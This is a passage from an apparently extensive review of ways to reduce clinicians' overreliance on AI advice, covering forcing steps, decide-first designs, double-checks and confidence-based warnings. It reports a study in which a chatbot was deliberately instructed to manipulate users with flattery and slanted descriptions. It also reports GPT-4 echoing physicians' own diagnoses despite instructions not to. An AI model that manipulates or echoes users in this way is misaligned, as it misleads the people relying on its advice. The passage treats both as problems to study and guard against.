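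Hallaert and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0455. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the people who behaved differently in the two versions. The usual form of the test relies on an approximation that isn't accurate for four people. The exact calculation is simple. If the pop-up made no difference, each of the four would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all four go the same way is then

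2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125

or one in eight. With only four such doctors, no possible result could have fallen below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The pop-up may well have had an effect, but this study is too small to show it.

The researchers counted changed diagnoses, which are not necessarily caught errors. A general practitioner had reviewed the suggested diagnoses for relevance and realism beforehand, and the researchers did not score the doctors' final diagnoses as right or wrong. Some of the seven may have corrected a poor suggestion, and others may have made a good one worse. The doctors also saw different cases with and without the pop-up. Random assignment evens this out on average, but with ten people one version could easily have received more of the weaker suggestions.

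The interviews are more informative than the counts. None of the doctors said they had noticed a difference between the two versions, so the pop-up either took very little effort or was easy to click past. Three doctors who only partly agreed with the AI left its diagnosis unchanged both times. Two reasoned backwards to reconcile the AI's diagnosis with their own. The researchers recommend against prefilling the diagnosis, because doctors may leave it unchanged.

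### A warning compared with a written reply

None of these studies compared the same warning with and without extra effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did so outside medicine, in a randomised experiment with 150 adults in the United States. Participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them at ten points in the conversations, for example with flattery or by describing one hotel much more warmly than another. Participants then had to choose whether to follow its suggestion.

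A separate program, represented by a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation in two of the five groups. When it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about what the chatbot had just written. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing, although any text was enough. Two other groups received a briefing on manipulation before they started, one of them with a writing exercise, and a control group received nothing.

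| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| Control | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group given the dismissible warning differed significantly from the control group. In that group, 13% chose the hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with half of the control group.

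The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the data don't show that requiring a written reply made the warning less effective. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 percentage point in favour of the written reply to about 20 points against it. The written reply may also have helped compared with no warning, since the interval for that comparison only just includes zero. Requiring a reply brought no clear benefit, although the researchers had predicted before the study that this version would work best.

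The measure also differs from a detection rate, because a suggestion that came with flattery might still have been good. Nobody actually paid for the worse hotel. The results cover only manipulative suggestions, so they do not show whether people who saw warnings also rejected more of the chatbot's ordinary advice. Participants could flag manipulative messages with an icon, but 80% never flagged one. The dismissible warning changed people's choices but did not make them more likely to report the manipulation.

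A hospital can't use these results to estimate how many wrong diagnoses a similar warning would catch, because the program's warnings appeared at specific moments and described what to look for. When an AI system suggests a wrong diagnosis, there is usually no second program that can identify the error. The comparison is still useful for designers who assume that more effort must mean more protection.

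### Making it harder to accept or harder to override

As with required reasons, the effect of any effortful step probably depends on whether it makes advice harder to accept or harder to override. Unsure clinicians will tend to take the easier option, so they should reject more advice, good and bad, when accepting takes more effort, and less when overriding does.

The table below applies this to the earlier invented case of 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.34, and only the response bias (c) changes.

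| | Effort to override | No extra effort | Effort to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response bias (c) | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 10) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 90) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Making the AI's advice harder to override produces the fewest wrong decisions here, because most of the advice is good, but it also lets through the most AI errors. A hospital that added this step to catch AI errors would have let more of them through.

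Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, used a computer simulation of psychologists assessing depression and post-traumatic stress with AI. They ran 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 recorded interviews. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's assessment by 23%.

The result follows largely from how the simulation works. Each simulated psychologist has a probability of confirming the AI's assessment, raising its severity or lowering it, and the program picks one of these actions at random according to those probabilities. The program represents friction as a threshold, and it changes any override whose probability falls below that threshold to a confirmation. Suppose a psychologist has a 70% chance of confirming, an 18% chance of raising the severity and a 12% chance of lowering it. With the threshold at 15%, every attempt to lower the severity becomes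 a confirmation, and acceptance rises from 70% to 82%.

These percentages are invented, but the rule can only increase acceptance. The simulation therefore shows what happens if effort discourages clinicians from overriding advice they're inclined to accept. It isn't evidence that real psychologists behave this way, or that they would give up mostly unnecessary overrides and keep the important ones.

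Real software often unintentionally makes advice harder to override than to accept. The Namur prototype required doctors to say whether they agreed with its diagnosis. They could agree with one click, but if they disagreed, they also had to write a paragraph to replace the diagnosis that the software had already entered. This gave them a strong incentive to accept, particularly at the end of a long shift. A designer could reduce that incentive by leaving the diagnosis field empty or by requiring the same amount of writing for either answer.

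Another possibility is to give clinicians information without a recommendation. In the experiment on mental health emergencies, the biased AI sometimes only flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports that people who saw these flags kept making unbiased decisions. This approach changes only how the software presents its output, so it takes none of the clinician's time. It's unclear whether it would work for a wrong diagnosis, because it's hard to describe a suspected diagnosis without suggesting it.

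None of the experiments with real people compared requiring a step to accept the AI's advice with requiring the same step to override it, so the effect of the step's position is still a plausible prediction.

### Why the results differ

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the results may be mixed because writing a reply used up attention that people needed for examining the chatbot's advice. This is plausible given how often people had to reply. The program caught about nine of the ten planned manipulations per person and raised about four alerts elsewhere, so people in the written-reply group had to type something roughly 13 times in 28 turns. The researchers also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings appeared during another task.

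But the researchers did not measure mental effort, and they present overload as a hypothesis. Hallaert and colleagues tried to gauge it by measuring the size of doctors' pupils, which widen with effort. The pupils widened more on average with the pop-up, but only eight doctors had usable data and the difference could be due to chance. In the meal experiment, people rated the task as equally difficult with and without forcing. Overload is therefore a better explanation for frequent written replies than for a single question or a wait.

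Waiting has a different weakness, because people can use the extra time however they like. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decisions in medical emergencies, describes an experiment in which people made an initial decision and then saw an AI recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Switching could help when the AI is right, but the result means that extra time doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical.

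Rationalisation is another possible explanation. A clinician who has already decided to accept the AI's answer can use a required explanation to build a case for it, and may end up more confident than before. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found cognitive forcing may worsen automation bias. The two Namur doctors who reasoned backwards rationalised in this way, although Hallaert and colleagues do not link this to the pop-up. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the hotel choice and a similar choice in their second task, where people who had to write replies followed the chatbot more than any other group, though they did not test this difference statistically.

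Over all ten manipulations, the written-reply group followed the chatbot less than people with no warning did. They should have followed it more if rationalisation were the main effect of writing. Rationalisation probably happens in some cases without cancelling out the warning's effect.

The wording of the question may matter too. Asking "Why do you agree?" prompts clinicians to defend the diagnosis, whereas asking "What finding would not fit this diagnosis?" makes them look for evidence against it, much like the older technique of ruling out an alternative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people judged arguments better when an AI presented its assessment as a question instead of an explanation. A hospital that wants written reasons could try the second question first, since it requires little more than the usual text box.

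Buçinca and colleagues favour low motivation as the explanation, and the failure among people with low need for cognition in the study by Vejandla and colleagues is consistent with this. Someone who doesn't want to think about a case can type a few words or wait for the button to work. However, need for cognition describes a person's general tendency, and a doctor who scores highly may still have little energy for the fortieth recommendation of a shift. Workload could have this effect on all clinicians, so it would be a mistake to treat low motivation as a fault in some of them.

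Lack of knowledge probably explains more than any of these. Thinking harder only helps if it leads to information that exposes the error. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient on fewer than half of the questions where the AI was wrong, so many participants couldn't have corrected it however long they thought. In the chatbot experiment, both hotel listings linked to Google, so participants could easily identify the hotel with worse ratings, and the warning worked particularly well there.

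Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two more experiments, one on finding the shortest route through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. Some participants received only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. They followed wrong suggestions less than people with no explanation, but the full explanation, which gave people what they needed to check the answer, worked better still.

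Decision support might show the clinician the passage in the notes on which a language model based its conclusion. A reflective question alone would leave the clinician to find that passage. If nothing in the record could show whether the conclusion was right, even a motivated doctor with plenty of time might have to order another test or ask a colleague.

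## Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's answer

Most prompts and requests for written reasons come after clinicians have seen the AI's answer, when it is hard to judge the case independently. In a decide-first procedure, the clinician reads the case and records an answer before seeing the software's advice, then keeps or changes that answer. Buçinca and colleagues included a version of this among their forcing steps.

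### What a first answer can and cannot protect

The clinician's recorded answer is an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. When the two differ, at least one is wrong, so the clinician has a specific reason to look again.

Recording a judgement first doesn't catch every AI error, because a clinician can abandon a right answer or make the same mistake as the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases and the clinician, working alone, would get 60 of them right. If the clinician keeps a right answer 80% of the time, as people did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, they catch 48 of the errors. Another 12 get through because the clinician switches to the AI's answer, and 40 because the clinician's first answer was also wrong. In some of those 40, the clinician and the AI will give the same wrong answer, which may make the clinician more confident in it.

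A clinician whose initial judgement is wrong may stick to it even when the AI is right. Studies that ask clinicians to record their judgement first therefore need to count changes towards right answers separately from changes towards wrong ones.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two points at which to show AI advice to radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each participant read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. A real AI model produced a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven participants saw this advice together with the image. The other eight entered provisional answers and then clicked a button to reveal the advice.

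Findings close to the 60% threshold give the clearest sign that early advice sways readers. The AI was almost equally confident about findings just below and just above the threshold, but it flagged only those above. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above. Radiologists who decided first reported 25% and 40%, so the flag seems to have influenced them about half as much.

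Radiologists who are less influenced by the AI don't necessarily make better decisions. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer. The table covers the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, where the majority view is most reliable.

| | AI visible from the start | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 62% | 66% |
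| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 4% | 6% |
| Reported a finding the AI had wrongly flagged | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a finding the AI had failed to flag | 27% | 25% |

Radiologists who decided first caught slightly more errors but also rejected slightly more correct answers. Sensitivity (d′) works out to about 2.1 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, so deciding first seems to have made radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at judging when to do so. If the AI was right on these findings as often as it was overall (94%), each extra error caught came with roughly eight extra rejections of correct answers, though this ratio is very approximate because the percentages are rounded. Total accuracy was 91% with the AI visible from the start and 90% when radiologists decided first.

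All four differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance, since one group had only eight people. The last row is the most disappointing. Searching the image before seeing any flags should help most with findings the AI overlooks, but the share missed was almost the same.

The order also mattered less for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged such a finding, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 65% if they decided first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants put more effort into the critical findings and relied less on the AI's flags. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated.

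Deciding first did not take measurably longer, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, participants' times ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the true difference could be more than a minute in either direction. Participants who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

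The participants had a single image of each animal and no history, and they knew that no treatment depended on their answers. But they were specialists doing something close to their daily work, unlike the participants in most earlier experiments on this question. Fogliato and colleagues cite two experiments with laypeople, one of which found a marginal gain from deciding first while the other found no difference.

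### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, with physicians seeing a language model's answer either before or after recording their own judgement. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with written instructions.

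In one group, 43 physicians first answered each case using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the AI's analysis, and had to revise or keep their answers. The other 27 physicians could use the AI from the start. In both groups, the system could produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own and commenting on each.

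Physicians who first answered on their own scored 75% on average before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The group that used the AI from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the parts most likely to affect a patient, the group that used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

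GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unaided score. When advice is this good, a procedure that makes doctors rely on it less is unlikely to show a benefit. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps physicians catch wrong advice. The GPT-4o trial included planted errors, but nobody had to decide first. A trial that included planted errors and required physicians to decide first would test this much more directly.

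Deciding first took 688 seconds per case and using the AI first took 631, a difference of 57 seconds that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, some of whom had pasted in the case without their own answers. All six were in the group that was supposed to decide first, so leaving them out partly undoes the randomisation. A hospital that wants a recorded first opinion can't rely on instructions alone and would need software that holds back the AI's advice until the clinician has entered one.

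The trial also revealed a problem that older decision support doesn't have. When the physician answered first, the model could read those answers before giving its own, and it did not always disregard them as instructed. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 14 of the 29 cases where the physician went first, but in only one of the 29 where the AI went first.

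This undermines the main purpose of the procedure. If the AI repeats the physician's wrong diagnosis, the physician sees what look like two opinions in agreement when there is only one. Earlier research has linked language models' tendency to repeat a user's view to training that rewards answers people like. The obvious remedy is to give the model only the case, save its answer, and have separate software compare it with the physician's.

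### Examples without a verdict

An AI system can also respond to a recorded answer without giving its own diagnosis. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Never tell me the odds* with 16 orthopaedists who looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. Ten were specialists and six were residents still in training.

For each of 18 X-rays, the doctor first recorded whether there was a fracture. The system then showed three similar X-rays from past patients with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's answer and one had the opposite diagnosis. The doctor compared them with the current X-ray and gave a final answer.

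The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. They changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the study doesn't establish a benefit. The study also had no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without the examples, so some of the 11 corrections may have come just from looking again.

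The doctors left 50 of their 61 wrong answers unchanged, possibly because two of the three examples always supported their first answer. Examples can also mislead, as in one case where the fracture was hard to see on an ordinary X-ray and the most similar past images came from patients without a fracture. None of the six residents became more accurate, although they rated the examples as more useful than the specialists did.

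Cabitza and colleagues describe this system as an example of "frictional AI", their name for decision support that deliberately leaves the user some interpretive work. Other examples include systems that offer several answers or none, present arguments for opposing diagnoses, or give slow or delayed advice. They worry that ready-made answers make clinicians dependent on the software and, over the years, less skilled. They hold designers responsible for preventing this, since users can't easily stay alert when a system is built to require no thought.

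They admit that the claim about dependence and lost skill still needs strong evidence, but argue that designers should assume it is true until someone shows otherwise. This caution is defensible when patients are at risk, but it would also apply to the risks of friction, such as rejected good advice and longer waits. A study with 18 images per doctor could not have shown whether doctors lose skill over years or whether friction prevents that loss.

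In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a follow-up in which clinicians choose between two diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. They were still collecting data when they published the design in 2025.

### How often first answers change, and in which direction

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, surveyed 420 US primary care physicians. Each read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or ADHD and rated whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for an ADHD assessment. The physicians then read a recommendation from a fictional AI tool and made a final decision.

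Among physicians who had considered her a poor candidate, 66.7% changed their minds when the AI recommended going ahead. Among those who had considered her a good candidate, about 22% changed their minds when the AI advised against it. Some physicians also changed when the AI agreed with them (18% of the first group and 5% of the second), possibly because the first question asked for a rating and the last for a yes or no. If the same proportions would have changed without the AI's disagreement, that disagreement accounts for about 48 of the 66.7 percentage points and 17 of the 22.

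Ryan and colleagues think physicians may feel more exposed to liability if they decline an action the AI has recommended. Another explanation is that the advice to treat came with a higher-certainty result than the advice not to treat. The survey can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the certainty.

Among physicians whom the AI had urged to go ahead against their first judgement, 66.7% changed their decision, but only about 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. They seem not to have been fully aware of its influence, or not to have wanted to admit it. A hospital that kept first answers could measure this influence without relying on physicians' own accounts. The survey had no correct answer, so these changes could have been improvements or mistakes.

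In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students could tell that the AI had influenced them but apparently not whether it had helped.

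The next table combines these results with those from the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which participants judged the images first without AI and then, weeks later, with it.

| Study | First answers | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, physicians | 146 | 52 | 12 |
| Hayden and colleagues, medical students | 185 | 65 | 26 |
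| Cabitza and colleagues, orthopaedists | 288 | 11 | 5 |
| Rosbach and colleagues, mostly pathologists | 560 | 29 | 38 |

The studies define "better" differently. For the physicians, it means a higher score on the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four points per case. They gained a total of 102 points in the cases where their scores rose and lost 13 in those where their scores fell.

Whether changing an answer helps or harms probably depends more on the quality of the advice than on the procedure. GPT-4 was better at the written cases than the physicians were, so moving towards its answer usually helped them. In the pathology experiment, the AI was often wrong, and harmful changes outnumbered useful ones. Recording a first answer did not by itself stop people from changing it to follow bad advice.

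### Whether a recorded answer anchors its author

One objection to deciding first is that people become attached to an answer once they have written it down. Clinicians would then keep wrong first answers as well as correct ones, even after seeing correct advice from the AI.

The veterinary study gives this some support. The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They often spent little time on the AI's advice. They also seemed surer of themselves than the group that saw the advice from the start. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

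Fogliato and colleagues offer several explanations from psychology. Returning to a finished task takes effort, people look for evidence that supports what they have already decided, and they tend to regret a reversed decision more, even when the reversal improved the result. In Everett's study, physicians who decided first scored lower on final diagnoses and next steps, which would also fit this objection.

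But other clinicians readily changed their recorded answers, including two thirds of the primary care physicians who first decided against treatment and then saw the AI recommend it. In the GPT-4 trial, 14 of the physicians who decided first did not converse further with the AI after receiving its analysis, but all 14 changed something in their answers.

The tasks may explain part of this contrast. The radiologists had 33 answers per image to reconsider, whereas the primary care physicians had one. Everett's physicians also had to state whether they were revising or keeping their answers. The radiologists had good reason to ignore flags they disagreed with, because only 52% of the AI's flags were correct according to the majority view of other radiologists.

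The veterinary software also set every answer to "no" by default, so a first answer that nobody had thought about would have looked the same as a careful decision that the finding was absent. Hospitals could avoid this by leaving the fields blank, although filling in 33 fields for every image would take longer.

None of these studies isolates the effect of writing an answer down, which would require a comparison group that forms an opinion before seeing the advice but doesn't record it. For now, the results suggest that people in some settings do become attached to their first answer, but that prominent or confident advice can overcome this attachment. If so, it would be better to make disagreements easy to see and answers easy to change than to stop asking for a first answer.

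### When two nurses check the same dose

Hospitals have long used a similar procedure for medicines, in which a second nurse checks a dose before the patient receives it. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes an independent check as two people checking the work separately, without knowing each other's results. A nurse might recalculate a chemotherapy dose from the order before comparing it with what the pharmacist prepared. In a primed check, the first person tells the second what to expect, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine". The second nurse is in much the same position as a doctor who sees the AI's answer before looking at the case.

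Independent checks are rare in practice. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and had written instructions on how to do it. Nurses independently checked only 36 of the 3,563 (1.0%). Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, and the remaining 231 received an incomplete check or none.

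Among doses that required a double-check, the error rate was 72 per 100 when nurses completed the check and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

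Results were better when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. The error rate was 29 per 100 with a check and 37 without (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95), even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses may have asked for help when something seemed doubtful, and so checked more attentively. They were also less likely to be multitasking when they asked for a check, which alone could reduce errors. The study included only 43 independent checks, too few to compare independent with primed checking.

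Other studies have rarely made that comparison either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of double-checking, but only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The review concludes that there is insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent.

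In simulations, a check can fail even when it covers the right step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports that double-checking increased detection in a randomised simulation, but only seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked identified the planted errors, compared with two pairs in the single-check group.

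The best test of truly independent checking is a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). Pairs of nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with two independent checks. They caught 66.3% of the errors with one check and 77.7% with two. The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

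Only experienced nurses benefited from a second check, with detection rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, detection was 73.0% with one check and 67.0% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found evidence of social loafing, putting in less effort because someone else shares the task. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

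As with re-typing, these results apply only in part to AI, because a diagnosis often can't be checked against the record the way a dose can. Software can enforce independence much more easily than a hospital policy can, by hiding each answer until both are recorded, but it can't make a clinician try hard on the first answer. Like the first nurse, a doctor who knows that the AI will look at the case next may record a quick answer and leave the rest to the software. A hospital could check for this by comparing the accuracy of these first answers with the accuracy of answers from similar doctors who won't get an AI opinion.

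## Extra checks only where an error is likely

At the Sydney hospital, double-checking was linked to fewer errors only when nurses chose to do it, perhaps because they asked for help when something seemed doubtful. Software could similarly add a check only for the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

To add checks only where an error is likely, the software needs a measurable signal that tends to differ between right and wrong recommendations, such as the model's confidence. When the signal crosses a set threshold, the software flags the recommendation and the clinician has to complete an effortful step. Other recommendations go through as usual.

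### What a flag changes

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A flag catches 40 of the wrong ones and also marks 95 of the 950 correct ones. If only flagged recommendations require an extra check, clinicians complete 135 checks instead of 1,000. At 30 seconds each, the checks take a little over an hour instead of more than eight. About 30% of the flagged recommendations are wrong (40 of 135), but ten errors are not flagged.

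The next table uses the hypothetical confirmation step from earlier, which raised the detection rate from 40% to 60% and false rejections from about 5.6% to 15.6%.

| | No check | Check on all 1,000 | Check on the 135 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 50) | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 950) | 53 | 148 | 62 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 83 | 168 | 84 |

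The selective check keeps eight of the ten extra catches and adds fewer than ten false rejections instead of 95. It might do better in practice, because a clinician who knows that 30% of flagged recommendations are wrong has more reason to look hard at each one than a clinician who sees the check on every recommendation, when only 5% are wrong.

However, the same flag becomes less useful as the AI improves. If only ten of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the flag still marks 80% of wrong ones and 10% of correct ones, it produces eight true flags and 99 false ones. Only about 7% of flags are true, so clinicians are likely to become habituated to them.

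Some older medical software flagged so much that it was hardly selective. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms left only 17.9% of the cancer-free cases unmarked, so radiologists had to dismiss marks on most normal mammograms.

### Where the warning can come from

The most obvious signal of a likely error is low model confidence, since many models already produce a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that recommendations with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. But a calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to check. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong recommendations.

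Confidence also fails to identify an error when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, which can happen if a patient differs from those in its training data. A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers, but that statement is also generated text and may be as wrong as the diagnosis.

Uncertainty can also determine when clinicians see the AI's advice. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of using AI, including one that showed its advice only in uncertain cases. Radiologists scored 83.0 without AI, 84.0 with AI throughout and 84.3 with AI only in uncertain cases, on a scale of how well they separated cancers from other cases (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the study doesn't show that either approach is better, but radiologists seem to have lost little by seeing the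 AI's advice less often.

Disagreement between models is another possible signal of an error. The software sends the same case to several models and flags the recommendation if their answers differ. This can expose a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that they all make. For example, if nobody has recorded a patient's penicillin allergy, every model that reads the notes may recommend penicillin.

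A clinician and an AI can also make the same mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system acted as the first reader of mammograms and a radiologist as the second. The radiologist missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed 32 of them. A rule that required an extra check when the two disagreed would have applied only to the other 13, which the AI had marked and the radiologist had dismissed, and might have caught some of them.

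A hospital could instead flag particular types of cases, such as recommendations for children or for drugs that are dangerous when the kidneys are failing. Such rules are easy to explain and don't depend on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. But the hospital needs to know where the AI tends to go wrong, and that can change when the manufacturer updates the model. A rule may also be too broad, like the one behind the duplicate-order warnings in Baltimore.

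The clinician's experience might also help decide where to add checks. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers did much worse than very experienced ones on the images with wrong suggestions. This supports giving junior staff more checks, but not exempting senior staff, because even the very experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong.

These signals can be combined. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose among four types of AI assistance for each question about prescribing exercise, based on the AI's uncertainty, an estimate of what the person knew about the question, and the person's need for cognition. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who used the version designed for accuracy made more accurate decisions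 than people with any other AI support, including support chosen at random.

This is encouraging for the general idea of matching help to the case. But the program varied what the AI showed and did not add a confirmation step, and exercise advice is very different from care on a hospital ward. To build the program, the researchers also needed data from 142 earlier participants who answered questions with known answers. A hospital would have to collect similar data for its own AI and staff.

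### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a warning based on several models in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. As in their earlier GPT-4o trial, physicians with AI training worked through six written cases, three of which came with planted errors. The new trial had 72 physicians and used advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

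The physicians opened a panel of advice that the researchers had prepared, rather than chatting with the model themselves, so everyone who consulted it for a given case saw the same recommendation. The control group saw only the advice. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

The registration for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the light worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

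- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard datasets.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%, and standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even then.

An average of 100% requires complete confidence from all three models, so one hesitant model was enough to turn a sound recommendation orange.

Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that a warning about doubtful advice can help physicians who use a language model, but the interval is wide and includes gains too small to matter much.

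The score alone does not give the detection rate. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, physicians earned 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis or nine for a reasonable one. They also earned one point each for plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, and suitable next steps.

If a physician lists three diagnoses, with one finding for and one against each, and three next steps, a perfect answer earns 30 points. Replacing a completely wrong top diagnosis with the right one adds 18 points, which raises the score on that case by 60 percentage points and the average over six cases by 10. If the 7.6-point gain was an average over six cases and came entirely from such corrections to planted errors, the detection rate rose by about 25 percentage points. The detection rate may not have risen if the gain came from better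 lists of findings.

The trial also showed physicians the accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show which one helped. Half of the advice was wrong, and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard datasets is presumably well above 50%. The accuracy figure alone should therefore have made physicians too trusting, which suggests that the light helped more. But the figure might also have made them more careful by reminding them that the model makes mistakes. To separate the effects, a trial would need two more groups, one that sees only the accuracy figure and one that sees only the light.

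A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it would mostly change how willing physicians are to reject advice. But a light that turns red more often for wrong advice gives them new information about the case, which could help them tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

Planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 helped rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had altered that advice in three cases. A model may easily detect an error that someone has inserted into its answer and still assign high confidence to an error it generated itself.

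Finally, physicians in the trial could ignore a red light, and they never saw it if they left the advice panel closed. The result supports giving physicians a signal, but the trial did not test whether they would do even better if a red light also required a written reason or a second opinion.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If software can identify doubtful advice, it could hide that advice and leave the decision to the clinician, an approach called selective prediction. The hidden advice can't mislead anyone, and developers have often assumed that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI.

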